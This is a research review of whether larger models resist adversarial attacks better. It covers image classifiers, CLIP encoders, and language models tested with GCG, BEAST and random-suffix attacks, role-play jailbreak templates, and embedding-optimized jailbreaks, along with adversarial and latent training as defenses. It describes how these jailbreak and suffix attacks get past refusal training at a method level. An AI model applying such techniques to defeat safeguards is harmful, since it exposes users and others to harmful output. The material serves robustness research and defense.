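Wang and colleagues also trained ViT-g, a model with about a billion parameters, on DataComp-1B. After further training on larger images, it reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% for ViT-H trained on the same number of images. The best earlier result was 59.6%, from a model with 197 million parameters trained only on ImageNet. ViT-H had already achieved most of the 11-point gain over that result, so the final increase in size contributed little.

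The improvement also carried over to attacks absent from training. The billion-parameter model was trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the whole change, the model was 70.4% accurate, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier model trained in the same way. A model that had learned to resist only one kind of attack would probably not have improved so much on another.

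### The ten-billion-parameter forecast

Bubeck and Sellke forecast that good robust models for ImageNet would need at least $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records set in 2024 make it possible to check this forecast.

| Dataset | Parameters | Images processed | Attack limit | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 366 million | 500 million | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
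| ImageNet | 1.01 billion | over 5 billion | 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Later models may have passed both figures. Such records usually come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests most models with AutoAttack. Its organizers also accept stronger attacks, so a model's listed accuracy can later fall.

The best ImageNet model in the table has a tenth as many parameters as the lower end of the forecast. Whether this refutes the forecast depends on what counts as a good robust model, which Bubeck and Sellke did not define numerically. The model's 71% accuracy under attack is far above what smaller models had achieved, but it is 13 points below its accuracy on clean images, and the attack limit is only 4/255. Someone could cite that gap as evidence that ImageNet needs ten billion parameters, or cite the 71% in support of the lower estimate of the dimension of natural images, which would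 require only about $5.6 \times 10^8$ parameters.

The forecast also assumes that the model trains on only the 14 million images of the full ImageNet collection and fits the noise in their labels. Researchers now train the best models on larger datasets such as DataComp-1B, which has 1.3 billion images. For that dataset, the same calculation would require around $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ parameters, about a hundred times more, but in practice the extra data made the models more robust. As with the CIFAR-10 networks, the bound probably does not apply, because the model processes each image only about four times.

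The AdvXL results suggest that a shortage of data held back robust ImageNet models at least as much as small network size, the cause Bubeck and Sellke had suspected. Using a larger network barely helped when training on ImageNet alone, and the big gains came when the dataset grew too. However, the largest network tested had a billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how well a network of the size Bubeck and Sellke predicted would do with the same data.

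### Large image encoders with and without adversarial training

Many vision-language models use an image encoder from CLIP. The encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to describe the picture or answer questions about it. These encoders were trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, so they offer a good test of whether large-scale training gives robustness without adversarial training.

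Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested several encoders against the same attack, with perturbations limited to 4/255. An ordinary CLIP model correctly classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet images but none of the attacked ones. Its accuracy under attack was also 0% on 14 other image datasets. Their own model, ΔCLIP, which was trained against attacks from the start on DataComp-1B, scored 74.8% on clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack.

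ΔCLIP is larger than the ordinary model and was trained on different data, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. But the study also includes encoders that started as ordinary CLIP models of the same design and were then briefly adversarially trained on ImageNet. The best of these correctly classified 42.5% of attacked ImageNet images, so adversarial training raised robust accuracy from zero without increasing model size.

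The short training did not carry over well to other kinds of images. On a dataset of car models, the best of the briefly trained encoders scored 12.7% under attack, while ΔCLIP scored 88.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that brief training on ImageNet overfits to ImageNet. ΔCLIP was robust on most of the datasets but did badly on satellite images, scoring 37.8% on clean images, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary CLIP model, and 5.0% under attack.

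In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) made a cleaner comparison by connecting encoders of the same size to the same seven-billion-parameter language model. They used CIDEr, where higher is better, to measure how closely the resulting captions matched human ones. The table gives the scores for a standard set of photographs, first without an attack and then under a strong combination of attacks limited to 8/255.

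| Image encoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, ViT-L | 121.3 | 1.6 |
| CLIP with short adversarial training on ImageNet, ViT-L | 108.7 | 17.9 |
| AdvXL trained on captions, ViT-L | 120.3 | 53.1 |
| AdvXL trained on captions, ViT-H | 122.7 | 57.2 |
| AdvXL with further training on ImageNet, ViT-g | 108.4 | 45.3 |

Encoder size mattered much less than what the encoder was trained on. At the same size, large-scale adversarial training raised the score under attack from 1.6 to 53.1 and left the clean score almost unchanged. Moving to a larger encoder added only about four points. The largest encoder, with a billion parameters, did worse than both smaller AdvXL encoders because its further training on ImageNet classes had removed some of what it had learned from captions.

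Malik and colleagues go further and conclude that training on captioned images is the critical factor and that scale alone is not enough. Part of their evidence is that a ViT-B encoder trained against attacks on ImageNet alone did poorly. But that encoder was also smaller and trained on far less data, so the comparison does not show which difference was decisive. The largest encoder's weaker result is better evidence, because that encoder was also trained on a web-scale dataset.

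Both studies also adversarially trained the whole vision-language model. This worked only when the image encoder was already robust, so adversarial training isn't always sufficient either. Malik and colleagues found that when training started from ordinary CLIP, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100 to 55, and the score under the strongest attacks fell to zero. Starting from a robust encoder, the same training raised average accuracy on questions about attacked images from 25.9% to 30.2%.

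A defense that takes less compute is to add random noise to each image before the ordinary encoder processes it. In Malik and colleagues' tests, this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. It worked even against an attacker who knew about the noise and averaged over many random samples, but it failed against attackers who knew the whole system and fully adapted to it. The robust encoders also substantially reduced toxic replies to jailbreaks that pair an altered image with a harmful request, although none of their training had involved jailbreaks.

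## Controlled experiments on language models of different sizes

For image classifiers, adversarial training made a much bigger difference to robustness than size did. Text could be different, because an attacker adds whole words instead of slightly altering pixels, and because a language model learns from vast amounts of text before any task-specific training. In a study whose final version appeared in 2025, Howe and colleagues tested this on language models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of about 1,500, first with ordinary training only and then with adversarial training.

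### Models, tasks and attacks

Most of the results concern the ten Pythia models, which were trained on the same text with the same procedure, so size is almost the only difference between them. To turn each model into a classifier, Howe and colleagues replaced its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a smaller one that scores two labels. The classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each one for three passes over 20,000 ordinary examples of its task. They also used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. These models are newer and more capable, but their developers disclosed less about their training.

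The table lists the six classification tasks, with the lowest accuracy on unaltered inputs for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Task | What the model decides | 7.6 million | 11.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | whether a movie review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
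| Harmless | which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

A seventh task, StrongREJECT, tests whether models refuse harmful questions. For this task, the researchers used the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already undergone safety training. The attack succeeds if GPT-4o judges that the model answered. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 55.6% of the questions, while the largest refused 98.1%.

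The study excludes inputs that a model got wrong before the attack. Otherwise, the smallest Qwen model would start with an attack success rate of 44%. Excluding them means that each model faces a somewhat different set of inputs. The smallest model is probably left with the questions it refuses most readily, which should make it look more robust, if anything.

All three attacks add a short suffix to the input, with a separate search for each input. RandomToken tries random suffixes until one works or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a white-box attack, repeatedly uses gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens in the suffix, tests some of them and keeps the best. BEAST needs only the model's outputs. It builds the suffix one token at a time and keeps several of the most promising versions at each step.

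The researchers ran GCG for ten steps on some tasks and only two on others to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. Success rates can therefore be compared between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks.

### Size without safety training

Without adversarial training, the effect of size on robustness depended on the task. On IMDB, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review it had classified correctly, but fooled the largest on fewer than 20%. On Spam, attack success was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. On WordLength, size made no clear difference to robustness, even though larger models were better at the task.

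Results for Qwen2.5 were similarly mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear. Robustness also varied less with size than it did in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen's very large training set also contributed.

Some of the irregularity is probably due to chance. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), an early version of the study, Howe, Zając and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Pythia saved at different points in the last tenth of pretraining and varied the random starting values of the new last layer. Together these changes affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size did. Their blog post on the same experiments, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), suggests that training can settle on any of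 many solutions that work equally well on clean data, only some of which are robust. They had only one pretraining run for each size, so the rise on Spam may partly reflect an unlucky run, but the IMDB trend is too large to dismiss this way.

Other families of undefended models show no consistent trend either. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that attack success fell with size in the BERT and RoBERTa families but rose in GPT-2. Average success rates were all between 42% and 47%, so neither trend was large. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences into the text worked better as size increased.

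The best evidence that size generally helps comes from in-context learning, where the prompt includes examples of the task. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 pretrained models and found that those with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts withstood almost no tampering with the prompt. Among the more accurate models, those with greater capacity generally withstood more, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. Part of this pattern reflects ability, since a model that cannot do the task has no correct answers for tampering to change. But the trend among the more accurate models suggests that size can help by itself in some settings.

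### How attack success grows with computation

Results were much more regular when Howe and colleagues varied the attacker's computation. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computation spent on the attack, they found that

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \approx a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b .$$

The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success, so doubling the computation multiplies the odds by $2^a$. For example, if $a = 1$ and the attack succeeds on 10% of inputs (odds of 1 to 9), doubling the computation raises the odds to 2 to 9, a success rate of about 18%. Success rates rose smoothly in this way in both families, with no sign in the tested range of a point where more computation stops helping.

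Each attack step takes more computation on a larger model, whether or not that model is more robust, so the researchers divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so one attack step uses the same fraction of pretraining computation at every size. By this measure, larger Pythia models were usually harder to attack and often had a smaller $a$, which means the attacker gained less from each doubling of the attack's computation. Exceptions included RandomToken on WordLength and BEAST on Spam. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of attack steps.

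### Refusal in safety-trained models

In the refusal task, unlike the classification tasks, each increase in the size of the Qwen2.5 chat models made GCG less successful. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They found that larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, and larger chat models may benefit from safety training in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not vary the chat models' safety training. The trend could also be due to differences between this task and the other six, or to differences in how the developers trained each size.

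Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, tested three of the same chat models on a different set of harmful requests. They also found a steady trend for GCG, but almost no trend for a much simpler attack that places the request in a ready-made jailbreak template, such as a role-play. The table gives the computation (in trillions of operations) that an attacker needs on average to succeed on half of the requests, and the success rate after ten attempts.

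| Model | GCG: computation | GCG: success | Templates: computation | Templates: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

Most of the twentyfold increase in computation for GCG comes from model size, because the biggest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest and each attack step therefore takes roughly 15 times as much computation. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger models were harder to fool, but there was no such fall for the templates.

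Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 from successive stages of training. GCG succeeded on every request against the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse. The success rate fell to 31% after the first stage of further training, then rose to 52% and 54% after the next two. Training therefore changed robustness substantially without any change in model size.

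### Adversarial training in rounds

To study defense directly, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia classifiers at every size and Qwen2.5 classifiers up to 7 billion parameters. Each round had three steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
2. Select 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean training set. At most 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent examples and those with a high loss.
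3. Train the model on these examples and save a copy for testing.

The researchers strengthened GCG during training, from about 8 steps to 64, because a fixed attack would soon stop finding mistakes. To spend similar amounts of computation on every model size, they trained the largest Pythia model for five rounds and the smallest for sixty.

Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks it cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought models of all sizes below 5%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved. The gains also held against a version of GCG with twice as many steps as the strongest one used in training. On the Spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% of Pythia's pretraining computation reduced the success rate of an attack using 0.0001% of the pretraining computation from 50% to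 less than 10%.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues call this sample efficiency. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and the reduction in rounds was too small to offset this, so larger models had worse compute efficiency. A larger model may still be worth the extra computation when people write the attacks by hand, because examples are then scarce. If a program generates the attacks, a smaller model reaches the same robustness with less computation.

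When a larger model started out more robust than a smaller one, it kept its lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates on the scale used in the formula for attack success.

Rounds are hard to compare across model sizes because the attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over five rounds for the largest model but over sixty for the smallest. In the third round, the largest model trained against an attack of about 42 steps and the smallest against one of about 11. Training on much stronger attacks could account for some of the larger model's apparent sample efficiency. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the 2024 experiments used a ten-step attack at every size and also found that larger models learned in fewer rounds.

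*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial training in search models, which match queries with documents. Without adversarial training, no scaling law fitted the models' robustness to attacks well. Adversarial training improved robustness at all sizes, and robustness then followed a scaling law closely.

### What changed after the 2024 version

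Howe and colleagues were more optimistic about size in the 2024 version of their paper than in the final one. They wrote in the 2024 abstract that larger models "respond substantially better to adversarial training", and in the final abstract that scale "improves sample efficiency in adversarial training, though it worsens compute efficiency".

| | 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest adversarially trained Pythia model | 909 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
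| Rounds | up to 30 at every size | 5 to 60, with more for smaller models |
| Robustness late in training | larger models appeared to level off at lower attack success | all sizes fell below 5% attack success |
| Training on RandomToken, testing on GCG | larger models gained more | smaller models gained more |

In their blog post, Howe and colleagues pointed out a weakness in the early evidence that larger models have a lasting advantage. Each training round takes more computation on a larger model, so giving every size the same number of rounds gives small models less computation. Showing that small models could not catch up would require training them for many more rounds. Howe and colleagues did this in the final version, and the small models also reached low attack success rates.

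In the 2024 version, a model with 17.6 million parameters was more robust after eight rounds of adversarial training than one with 44.7 million parameters was after four, and its training took slightly less compute. Howe and colleagues also noted that a small adversarially trained model was more robust than a large model trained only on clean data. Later results did not overturn this second comparison, which is the study's clearest evidence that training can matter more than size.

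### Transfer to unseen attacks

Defenders rarely know which attack they will face, so the researchers also tested models on attacks absent from training. Models of every size that were trained against GCG also became robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. Their improvement against BEAST was roughly proportional to their improvement against GCG, so model size neither helped nor hurt.

Transfer from a weak attack to a strong one was less successful. Training against RandomToken reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models still benefited from learning simple skills, such as handling unexpected text at the end of the input, while larger models needed training against more sophisticated attacks.

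This reversed the 2024 finding. In that version, four rounds of RandomToken training reduced GCG's success rate below 25% on models with more than 100 million parameters, while the rate on smaller models stayed near 70% after ten rounds. But the test attack ran for only ten GCG steps, compared with 128 in the final version, so the large models may have learned to resist a short search but not a long one. This explanation is uncertain because other parts of the procedure also changed.

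Size helped most when the attack's position changed. The researchers trained the models on attacks at the end of the text, then tested them with the attack tokens inserted 90% of the way through. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. The smallest Qwen2.5 model handled the new position on Spam but not on Harmless.

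Robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size when the attack came at the beginning of the text. This test used only one random seed because prefix attacks take a lot of compute, but the failure makes sense. In their blog post, Howe and colleagues speculated that large models might learn to ignore the last ten tokens if those tokens look suspicious. That rule would work against any suffix, and perhaps against tokens inserted near the end, but not against a prefix.

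Safety training can fail to transfer in a similar way. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version given extra safety training on attacks written in natural language. An attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests succeeded on 98% of requests against the original and 75% against the version with extra training. GCG, which adds suffixes that are not natural language, succeeded on 36% against the original and 67% against the version with extra training. The extra training made a model of the same size more vulnerable to an attack that the training had not covered.

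### The balance between offense and defense

Attack and defense both improve with computation, so Howe and colleagues plotted them against each other. The horizontal axis shows the computation $D$ spent on adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the computation $A$ an attacker must spend on one input to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, and the results for each model size lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

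$$A = c\,D^{s}.$$

The slope $s$ determines which side gains when both use more computation. If $s = 1$, doubling the defender's computation doubles the computation the attacker needs. All the measured slopes were below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much computation for training forces the attacker to use only ten times as much. If the attacker's computation also grows a hundredfold, attack success rises above 2%. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

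A slope below 1 means that the defender cannot keep up by continuing to train the same model while the attacker's compute grows at the same rate. It does not mean that a particular attack takes less compute than the defense in total, because the defender spends compute on training once, while the attacker spends it on every input.

Larger models might change this. On the plot, their lines lay higher and further to the left, so the attacker needed more computation for a given amount of defensive training. If this trend continues as models grow, the line for a large enough model will enter the region where attacking takes more computation than defending. A defender could then gain by moving to larger models as well as by training longer, even if the slope for each model stays below 1.

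Some of the shift would occur even if larger models were no harder to fool. Suppose a model $k$ times the size needs the same number of training rounds and the same number of attack steps for 2% success. Running it takes $k$ times as much computation, so both $A$ and $D$ are multiplied by $k$. Substituting into the formula gives

$$A = c\,k^{1-s}\,D^{s}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, the line is ten times higher at any given $D$, but the ratio of attack to defense computation after the same number of rounds is unchanged. The defender gains on that ratio only if larger models need fewer rounds or withstand more attack steps. Larger Pythia models usually did both, so some evidence supports the hope, but the upward movement of the lines overstates it.

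### Testing the extrapolation

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the public Pythia data with a plan registered in advance. The question was how much adversarial training a model of $N$ parameters needs to bring attack success below 10%. The answer was that the required computation grows as

$$N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times as large would need about 16 times as much defensive computation, or between 7 and 36 times at the ends of the interval. Pretraining computation in Pythia grows in direct proportion to $N$, so defense would take about a sixth as large a share of it.

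The larger model needs only about a sixth as many rounds, but if the computation per round is roughly proportional to $N$, it still uses far more computation overall. The result also supports the defender's half of the extrapolation, because defense requires less computation relative to pretraining as models grow. But the 10% target does not show how attackers would respond if their budgets grew with the models, so the result does not establish the long-run balance between attackers and defenders.

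Canale notes that the training recipe varied with size and makes no claim about current frontier models. Extrapolating from small models to larger ones also calls for caution. If the total effort is a sum of power laws with different exponents, the fastest-growing term eventually dominates, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the effort at larger sizes.

For example, suppose protection against one kind of attack takes $100\,N^{0.5}$ units of effort and protection against another takes $N^{1.2}$, with the smallest model counted as $N = 1$. Between $N = 1$ and $N = 100$, the total grows with an average exponent of about 0.55. Extending that trend to $N = 10^6$ gives about 190,000 units, but the true total is about 16 million, more than 80 times as much. A defender who has to resist prefixes, suffixes and jailbreaks written by people could underestimate the effort needed in the same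 way. The Pythia data don't rule this out, because they cover only a few closely related attacks.

### Cheaper attacks during training

Most of the computation in adversarial training on text goes into finding attacked examples, so Howe and colleagues suggested that latent adversarial training might shift the balance toward the defender. This method alters the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for words. Because activations can change by small amounts, gradients work as well as they do for images. The model then learns to give the right answer despite the changes.

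*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with training in rounds on the same kind of classification task. The table shows GCG's success rate on IMDB and how many times as much computation the rounds needed per training step.

| Model | No defense | Training in rounds | Latent training | Computation, rounds relative to latent |
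|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 97% | 19% | 14% | 5.7 times |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 99% | 35% | 10% | 5.0 times |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 58% | 2% | 22 times |

The largest model was the least robust after training in rounds but the most robust after latent training. The three models come from different families, so neither ranking isolates the effect of size. The number of rounds also ranged from four to seven, and the largest model trained at a lower learning rate to protect its clean accuracy. He and colleagues acknowledge that more rounds might have improved those results. With at most 100 test examples, the difference between 14% and 10% could easily be chance, though the difference between 58% and 2% could not.

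These tests still attacked the defended models with real suffixes, so robustness to changes inside the network carried over to attacks on the text. It is unknown whether latent training also improves the slope of the offense-defense plot, because He and colleagues left attacks with larger computation budgets to future work.

They also tested a version that kept the original network fixed and trained only a small correction to its internal activations. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this correction had about half a million parameters, or 0.0066% of the total. It lowered GCG's success rate from 97% to 15% and left clean accuracy at 98%. The undefended model was evidently large enough to be much more robust on this task, but ordinary training had not made it so.

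## Jailbreak rates across released models

Released chatbots differ in data and safety training as well as size, and some have separate filters that screen the conversation. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of parameter count from their jailbreak rates than from the Pythia experiments. But comparing released chatbots covers conditions those experiments left out, including free-form prompts, models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and attackers who win money for succeeding.

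### Three sizes and four designs

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, varied size and safeguards separately. They had 324 crowdworkers chat with an AI assistant and try to make it say harmful things. The assistant ran on one of twelve models, which combined three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) with four designs:

- a plain language model, with one example conversation in its prompt
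- a prompted model, with 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes 16 replies and a second model picks out the least harmful
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the prompted model to write replies that the second model scores highly

At each turn the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. The second model, called a preference model, learned from such choices to score how harmless a reply is. Ganguli and colleagues also used it to measure the results, scoring each of the 38,961 conversations by its most harmful reply.

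By this measure, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three designs showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, though often because their replies were evasive, and the RLHF model matched them at 52 billion parameters. Size therefore helped only when combined with RLHF. Howe and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion.

The evidence for the RLHF trend is weak, however. The workers' ratings of their own success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size. The trend appears only in a score that RLHF trains the model to raise, so the larger models may simply have become better at scoring well on the preference model. The workers' ratings are not very reliable either, since when three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among the raters was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

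The preference models also grew with the models they trained. The smallest RLHF model was trained using a preference model with 2.7 billion parameters and the largest using one with 52 billion, so better feedback could explain part of the gain.

With only three sizes, there is also a one-in-six chance that scores would rise steadily with size even if size had no effect. Across four independent designs, the chance of at least one such rise is about 52%. Each average covers more than 1,000 conversations, so it is fairly precise, but there was only one trained model for each size and design. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, chance differences in training affected robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size.

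The scores also depend on how skilled the attackers were. The research team found that the RLHF model would write offensive text if asked to play a malevolent character, but this kind of attack does not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

### Opposite trends in the same models

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) reviews several later studies with conflicting results on whether larger models are more robust. HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak benchmark from 2024, showed no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek, the success rate of GCG, the gradient-based suffix attack, rose with size, from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. But in one family of small models, direct harmful requests worked about four times as often on a 1.6-billion-parameter model as on a 12-billion-parameter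 one.

Two studies from late 2026 reached opposite conclusions about some of the same models. Pal tested twelve models ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests, then the same requests inserted into published jailbreak templates.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 46 models and adapted its attack to each open-weight one. A language model fine-tuned for the task writes a starting prompt. An optimizer then adjusts the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the target model) to make compliance more likely and refusal less likely. A final step converts the adjusted embeddings back into text. The table gives attack success rates for the Qwen2.5 chat models in both studies. The *JailBound* rates are for the version of the search that aims for the highest success.

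| Parameters | Pal: plain request | Pal: template | *JailBound*: starting prompt | *JailBound*: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| 1.5 billion | – | – | 5.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 billion | – | – | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 18.8% | 57.8% |
| 14 billion | – | – | 16.4% | 71.6% |
| 32 billion | – | – | 9.5% | 26.4% |
| 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | – | – |

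In both studies, the largest Qwen2.5 model was much harder to attack than the 7-billion-parameter one. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was the most vulnerable of all twelve models in Pal's tests, but in *JailBound* it was less vulnerable than the 7-billion-parameter model, both before and after optimization. The studies also disagree about which of the two smallest Llama models is more vulnerable. Pal's templates worked on 65.6% of requests at 1 billion parameters and 53.8% at 3 billion, while the optimized attacks in *JailBound* worked on 31.4% at 1 billion and 44.6% at 3 billion.

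Mid-sized models were the most vulnerable in three of the model families in *JailBound*. Jailbreak success peaked at 14 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 9 billion in Qwen3.5 (71.6%) and 12 billion in Gemma 3 (65.4%). In the Llama and Vicuna families, it rose with size throughout, although the largest Llama model tested had only 11 billion parameters.

Wu and colleagues suggest that capacity affects how well a model can parse a complicated attack. If so, a very small model might resist an elaborate jailbreak because it cannot understand it. They did not test this idea. The peaks are also uncertain, because the study gives no error bars and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model breaks the pattern by falling far below both the next smaller and next larger models. Before optimization, the 14-billion-parameter model was slightly less vulnerable than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter ones. A fine-tuned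 version of the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the starting prompts, which may have made them easier to optimize against that model.

The low rate at 32 billion parameters may also reflect a poor search. Attacks that Wu and colleagues optimized on the 14-billion-parameter model had a transfer success rate of 48.4% against the 32-billion-parameter one. Even if that rate counts only attacks that had worked on the smaller model, it corresponds to about 35% of all the attacks. Attacks optimized directly on the 32-billion-parameter model worked only 26.4% of the time, so the direct optimization missed some attacks that would have succeeded.

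### Percentage points and odds

Pal's results also show that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. The table gives attack success rates for most of the twelve models and two measures of how much the templates raised those rates. Parameter counts for Gemini are not public.

| Model | Parameters | Plain | Template | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 18.1 |
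| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 10.9 |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 7.9 |
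| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 1.8% | 9.4% | 7.6 | 5.7 |

Templates seem to hurt the smallest Qwen2.5 model more than five times as much as the largest when the increase is measured in percentage points. They seem to hurt the largest slightly more when it is measured as the ratio of the template rate to the plain rate, since the largest model's rate rises sevenfold and the smallest's sixfold. Both measures depend heavily on the starting level. A rate that starts at 11.8% can grow at most 8.5-fold before it reaches 100%, while one that starts at 1.8% can grow 55-fold.

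Pal therefore compares log-odds. If $p_1$ is the success rate for plain requests and $p_2$ the rate with templates, the shift is

$$s=\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}-\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1},$$

and the templates multiply the odds of success by $e^s$. The same multiplier can look very different in percentage points. Multiplying the odds by eight takes a model from 2% to 14%, but takes another from 12% to 52%.

On this scale, the templates had a fairly similar effect on all twelve models. The shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9, so templates multiplied the odds by about 6 to 18. The average shift was 2.33 for the six small models and 2.00 for the large ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0.7, and mistakes by the judge could explain this small gap. The judge counted about seven successes among 400 plain requests to the best models. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about four of those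 seven were errors. Assuming also that it misses 10% of harmful replies, Pal finds that the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.03.

Large models in this study thus started from a lower failure rate, but they resisted the templates themselves little or no better than small models did. Percentage points are still more useful for someone choosing a model to deploy. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in templates, the smallest Qwen2.5 model would answer about 708 and the largest about 126.

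### Confused replies and mistaken judges

In Pal's tests, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's replies to templates were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% for the largest. Some of these confused replies contained fragments of harmful material, and the judge could count them as successful jailbreaks. A stricter judge might count them as failed ones, which would make the small model look safer.

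To see how much this could matter, Pal subtracted the confused replies from each model's success rate. The rates for Qwen2.5 become 39.7% at 0.5 billion parameters, 38.9% at 7 billion and 11.2% at 72 billion. The difference between the two smaller models almost disappears, while the largest remains much harder to attack. The subtraction deliberately removes too much, because some confused replies never counted as successes. But the result suggests that differences in how confused replies are treated could explain part of the disagreement with *JailBound* about the smallest models.

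Pal also had one person check about 80 replies per model. Agreement between this person and the judge fell steadily as the attack success rate rose, from 0.91 for the most robust models to 0.71 for the smallest. The measurements are therefore least reliable for the models with the highest measured success rates. The agreement score does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

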